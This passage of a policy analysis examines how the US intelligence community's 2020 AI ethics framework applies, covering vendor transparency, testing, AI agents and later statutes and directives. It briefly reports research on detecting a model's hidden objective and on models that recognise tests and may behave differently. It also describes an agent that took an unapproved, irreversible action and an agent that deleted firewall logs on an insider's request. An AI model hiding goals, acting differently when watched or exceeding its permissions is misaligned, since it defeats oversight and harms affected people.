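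Vendors disclose little of this publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for transparency. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed their criteria and added companies. Training data was among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95, but a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Buying an open model doesn't solve the problem, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release open models, averaged only 30.

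No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may score well but still do the job badly, so an agency shouldn't rely on published scores. Intelligence agencies have an unusual advantage in testing because a vendor is unlikely to have trained on their secret records. The broker's records are less reliable for testing, since the vendor could have bought and trained on them too.

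Even a good private test can't fully replace access to the training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. They also cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The testing team should make its tests look like ordinary work and keep comparing the results with what happens after deployment.

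Language models may also give different answers to the same input, so the team should run each test record several times. A single test run would show about 90% recall whether a model always misses the same ten of 100 relevant records or misses each one at random a tenth of the time. In the first case, running the model three times would find no more records. In the second, three runs would together find 99.9% of them, but would also wrongly flag more records.

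An answer is easier to trace if the agency connects the model to a searchable database, because the team can then log which records the model retrieved. Feldman explains that this leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the model may still draw on what it learned in training without making this clear, so an analyst has to check that the retrieved record supports the answer.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation do the risk assessments it has the best information for. The vendor would document the training data, and the agency would test the model on its own task. Vendors may disclose more if asked. When the index's researchers requested reports from companies in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. An agency with a contract to offer should be able to get at least as much. If it can't, it might still use the model to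 draft translations that a linguist checks, but I would not expect the model to meet ODNI's minimum for picking out suspects.

### Systems that act

In most of its questions, ODNI assumes that a person decides what to do with a system's output. An AI *agent* can take actions itself, such as sending messages or changing files. If the agency let an agent request a customs hold on every shipment it flagged, the agent could request 9,999 wrongful holds in an afternoon, and reviewers would need about 20 days to find them all.

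Agents can also do things that nobody requested. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for a user in Australia. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

ODNI asks about access controls for the people who operate a system, but not about what the system itself can access. More recent guidance covers this in detail. The NSA and four other agencies co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its advice suggests several questions that a team could add to ODNI's:

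- Which systems can the agent read or change, and does the task require all of that access?
- Can it create other agents, and what may they do?
- Which actions are hard to reverse, and who has to approve them beforehand?
- Does the agency log every action somewhere the agent can't alter it?

The guidance illustrates the danger of excessive access with an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies also advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

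Naming an accountable human is harder when several agents share a task, because their separate logs may not show which one caused a mistake. Testing is harder too. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

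For now, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out using an agent for the screening work, because the records are sensitive. On a looser reading, an agent with read-only access could fetch shipping papers for a reviewer, but a person would still have to request every hold.

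## How far the framework binds intelligence agencies

The framework was only advice in 2020. Congress gave it some legal weight in December 2022, and ODNI gave it more in January 2025. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the documents that several of the newer rules depend on, so agencies now have to work out what still applies.

### What Congress requires

Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the Director of National Intelligence to set AI policies for the IC and keep them consistent with "the principles outlined in the guidance" of 2020, "or any successor guidance". Congress cited the principles and the framework as if they were one document with a long title, so it is unclear whether it meant only the six principles or also the framework's ten aims. Neither reading makes the 103 questions compulsory, because the section requires consistency only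 with principles.

The clause binds only the Director, and only when making policy. A project team could skip every question without breaching it, but a Director who told agencies to stop looking for bias in their software would probably be in breach. However, the Director controls the guidance, and could publish weaker principles first and then a weaker policy consistent with them. The clause has no penalty, so Congress's intelligence committees would have to notice a breach and object.

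In December 2023 Congress added a list of policies that the Director had to establish within a year and must review annually. Several of them turn questions from the framework into requirements. ODNI had asked teams how often they should check a model, and Congress told the Director to specify conditions for monitoring, retraining and retiring models. The Director also had to set minimum documentation requirements, a subject ODNI had raised by asking what information an agency should require from a vendor. ICD 505, which cites this statute as part of its authority, came out 26 days after the deadline.

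The next relevant intelligence act is Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its section 6602, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs, including its fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. This duty covers the invented screening system. An agency head could hardly claim to have evaluated its fairness without knowing that it wrongly flags one language group about five times as often as another. But Congress didn't specify how often agencies must evaluate a system or who should see the results.

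According to congress.wiki's copy of the amended section 3334m, the IC also has to set testing standards in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. In 2020, ODNI officials argued that the agencies were too varied for common rules. That argument is weakest for tasks like translation, which many agencies do in similar ways, and Congress sensibly started there. A team with an unusual task, such as finding one smuggling network, would still have to design most of its own test.

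Congress may amend the section again. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would add rules for AI agents, which the framework does not cover. The Director would have a year to review how agents get access to intelligence, and until then could not let outside departments use IC information in their own agents. The Director would then issue guidance, after considering measures such as logging every action and reversing unauthorised ones.

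The bill does not change the ethics clause. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee explained that another section would write ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, into law. It did not propose the same for the framework. The committee recommended in August 2026 that the Senate pass the bill, and ExecutiveGov reported that the House Intelligence Committee had approved its own version.

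### What ODNI's directive adds

ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better known as ICD 505, binds the agencies themselves. It requires every IC element to develop safeguards for privacy and civil liberties that include, "at a minimum", adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics, "such as" the framework and the principles "or successor documents". Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before he left office. The Trump administration later made technical amendments to reflect its orders against diversity programmes, but kept the requirement on ethics guidance.

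The framework lists questions without set answers, so it is hard to say what adhering to it involves. An agency could argue that it adheres if its teams think about the questions that seem relevant. But the agency has to consult its civil liberties officer, who could reasonably ask for at least a written record, because the framework calls for one so often.

The framework's clearest obligations are probably the few sentences in which ODNI wrote "must". If the agency deployed the screening system without any accuracy test, nobody could seriously say it had followed the framework.

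Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to a free public chatbot if the agency hasn't modified it, gets it on the same terms as everyone else and uses it lawfully. The directive also doesn't cover trials of a product an agency is thinking of buying, provided the agency doesn't otherwise use it in operations. That exemption would presumably end if an analyst acted on a lead from the trial. Intelligence offices within larger departments, such as the Treasury's, get a third exemption for department software that they don't use for intelligence and that runs outside IC networks.

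Agencies can also grant themselves waivers from the minimum practices in an IC-wide framework for managing AI risk. They have to report each waiver within three days to the IC's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Neither official has to approve it. However, the waiver clause as written covers only those practices, so it doesn't allow an agency to waive the ethics guidance.

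Elsewhere in ICD 505, ODNI turned several of the framework's questions into duties.

| Question in the framework | Duty in ICD 505 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| How do you mark AI outputs? | Tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced IC data | Operational or security reasons may prevent this |
| Who is accountable? | Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency; staff answer for conclusions they reach with AI | No named person for each system |
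| Which version was in use? | Register every model and track its provenance | The IC's chief AI officer decides what an entry contains |
| How often will you check the AI? | Audit it periodically | No fixed interval, and agencies audit themselves |
| Where does a human decide? | Let staff review, challenge and reject AI findings | Only "when appropriate" |

The right to reject findings may be the most useful of these for the reviewers in the hypothetical case, since a manager might otherwise treat a high score as an instruction. But a reviewer with less than five minutes per flag will rarely have time to justify rejecting it.

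### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

ICD 505 was written to advance Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, and the White House framework that accompanied it. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

On a plain reading of the texts, the 2020 ethics framework remains in effect. It predates NSM-25 by more than four years, so it can hardly count as guidance associated with NSM-25, and Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, doesn't mention it. Congress refers to the framework in a statute, which a president can't repeal by memorandum. Trump also ordered officials to carry out NSPM-11 "consistent with applicable law".

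ICD 505 directs agencies to assess the impact of their AI consistently with NSM-25, the 2024 White House framework and guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer. Of these, only the civil liberties officer's guidance may still apply. The IC-wide risk framework must also include at least the banned uses and risk practices from the two 2024 documents. A cautious lawyer might argue that ICD 505 adopted those rules as they stood in January 2025, and that they bind agencies until ODNI amends the directive. Another might reply that a reference to a rescinded document has no effect. The second reading seems closer to what the White House wanted, but under it the directive would still require a risk framework without setting its minimum content.

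ICD 505 itself seems unlikely to count as "associated guidance", although it was meant to advance NSM-25. The directive draws its authority from statutes and Executive Order 12333, and it is one way the Director carries out the duty to set AI policies. ODNI still included it in its list of directives on 15 July 2026. A copy from 30 July still cited NSM-25, so ODNI had not yet updated the references.

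The screening team probably still has to follow the ethics guidance, mark outputs and register the model. It is much less clear whether the team needs an impact assessment and what it should contain.

The White House ordered the federal budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, keeping it as close as appropriate to the rules for other government systems. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. The timing matters because agency heads must update their policies to match NSPM-11 "following the issuance" of the new guidance, and then review them every year.

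Some of the framework's questions would fit easily into updated policies. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A team that wants notice of every update from its vendor can now cite the memorandum. The NSA and the Director also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could help teams with little experience designing tests.

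Other questions fit less well with White House policy. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and provide the most advanced models "without delay", whereas ODNI starts by asking whether a team needs AI at all. A manager under pressure to deploy quickly could easily see that question as an unnecessary barrier. ODNI also asks whether the team is "diverse enough in disciplinary, professional, and other perspectives" to minimise human bias. The framework still included this question in late July, even though the administration had amended ICD 505 because of its orders on diversity.

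### The dispute over NSPM-11

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated. It says the memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the government dangerously dependent on single vendors, but it doesn't identify the provisions responsible. It also says that agency heads will remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It noted that the 2024 framework banned some uses, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices, and that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent. EPIC also objected that the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although US privacy and constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens.

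EPIC is right that NSPM-11 lacks detail. Its ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new restriction and doesn't tell a team which uses of AI would be unlawful. But EPIC made this criticism four days after the memorandum, and the governance policy that the memorandum orders could restore some of the minimum practices. The reference to citizens is worrying mainly as a signal, because a permanent resident whose payments the screening system flags is still a US person under Executive Order 12333, and the memorandum doesn't change that.

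Two former officials assessed the memorandum more sympathetically, writing separately in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, saw it as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft experiments, found "more continuity than change". He thought the emphasis on human responsibility matched Biden's policy, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out.

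Their argument is easier to accept for commanders than for software projects. NSPM-11 clearly makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" accountable, but the head of a large agency won't know how often one screening system is wrong in one language. ODNI's questions about the accountable human are meant to identify someone who does know. An agency needs both people, and NSPM-11 as written guarantees only the accountable leader.

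### A new title for the 2020 text

By 21 November 2026, ODNI had retitled all four documents on its *AI Ethics* page to follow Trump's "super intelligence" order. The four are the framework, the principles, the 2024 White House framework and the interim guidance on foundation models. The page still used their old titles on 7 July.

The new name probably makes no legal difference. Congress still refers to the guidance by its old title, but the renamed document is either the same guidance or its successor, and the statute covers both. The bigger risk is that practitioners will mistake the new title for a new edition. The full text that ODNI was publishing on 28 July was still "Version 1.0, June 2020", and the name change doesn't suggest that anyone has revised the questions since.

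The list is still a poor guide to what is in force. Somebody updated the 2024 White House framework's title on the list more than five months after the framework had probably lost its effect. A team should ask its general counsel which of the four documents apply, and record which version of the questions it answered.

ODNI calls the framework a "living document" and twice invites feedback. It asks project teams to decide how often to review their AI and to name the person who will do it, but it did neither for the framework itself. Congress requires a yearly review of the Director's policies, though ODNI could fairly say that an ethics guide isn't one of them.

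The guide has no questions about what an AI agent can access or change. This was a small failing while the guide was voluntary, but it became more serious once ICD 505 required agencies to follow it as a minimum safeguard. ODNI could fix this without waiting for Congress, since both the statute and the directive allow for a successor to the guide. The same wording would also let ODNI drop the questions about bias.

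The replacement may already be under way. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing a policy framework, with standards, to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tools. If the Director issues it as AI policy for the IC, the statute requires it to be consistent with the 2020 principles. The new framework would be a good test of that requirement if its text is public.

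### Who can see whether agencies comply

An agency that follows ICD 505 will produce many records about its AI, including audit results, registry entries, an inventory of restricted uses and a record of waivers. Under the directive, almost everyone who would see these records works in the IC. Agency staff can review and verify the audits. ODNI's civil liberties officer must report on AI oversight at least once a year to the Director, who is also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. The directive itself doesn't require agencies to publish these records or send them to Congress, although other reporting rules may apply.

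These records wouldn't necessarily show how a team answered the framework's questions. An auditor could confirm that the screening system is in the registry, has a version history and meets its performance target without learning whether anybody considered the plain search for known front companies. The statutes and directives set out what agencies must do, so they can't show whether a lawyer ever stopped a project because of an answer. ODNI's November list also omits the use cases that its officials promised in 2020, which would have been the easiest way to show the framework in use.

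Since January 2025, agencies have had to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced intelligence data. The Senate bill offers some indirect evidence that this marking has not been working well across the IC. In May 2026 the committee proposed a study of "whether the intelligence community should identify" information that AI had generated or materially modified, and of how to preserve that information afterwards. It also proposed compulsory labels for AI outputs that could inform lethal targeting, naming the model, the task and a contact person. The committee may, however, simply want labels that last longer than the ones agencies use now.

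The bill would also require the Director to tell the congressional intelligence committees twice a year about novel uses of AI that agencies were considering, including the risks, the tests completed and the tests still needed. Those reports would be classified, so the public would learn little, but Congress could ask questions before agencies used a system. The Director would also have to review AI in lethal targeting and report whether agencies tell users about the limits of their tools. That is close to what ODNI asks teams to document, though the review would not cover a system that screens payments.

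The same bill would abolish the post of IC Chief Data Officer, who is responsible under ICD 505 for setting minimum standards for documenting training data and helping to address unintended bias. If the bill passes in this form, ODNI will have to reassign those duties, or teams will have to decide for themselves how much to record about where their data came from.
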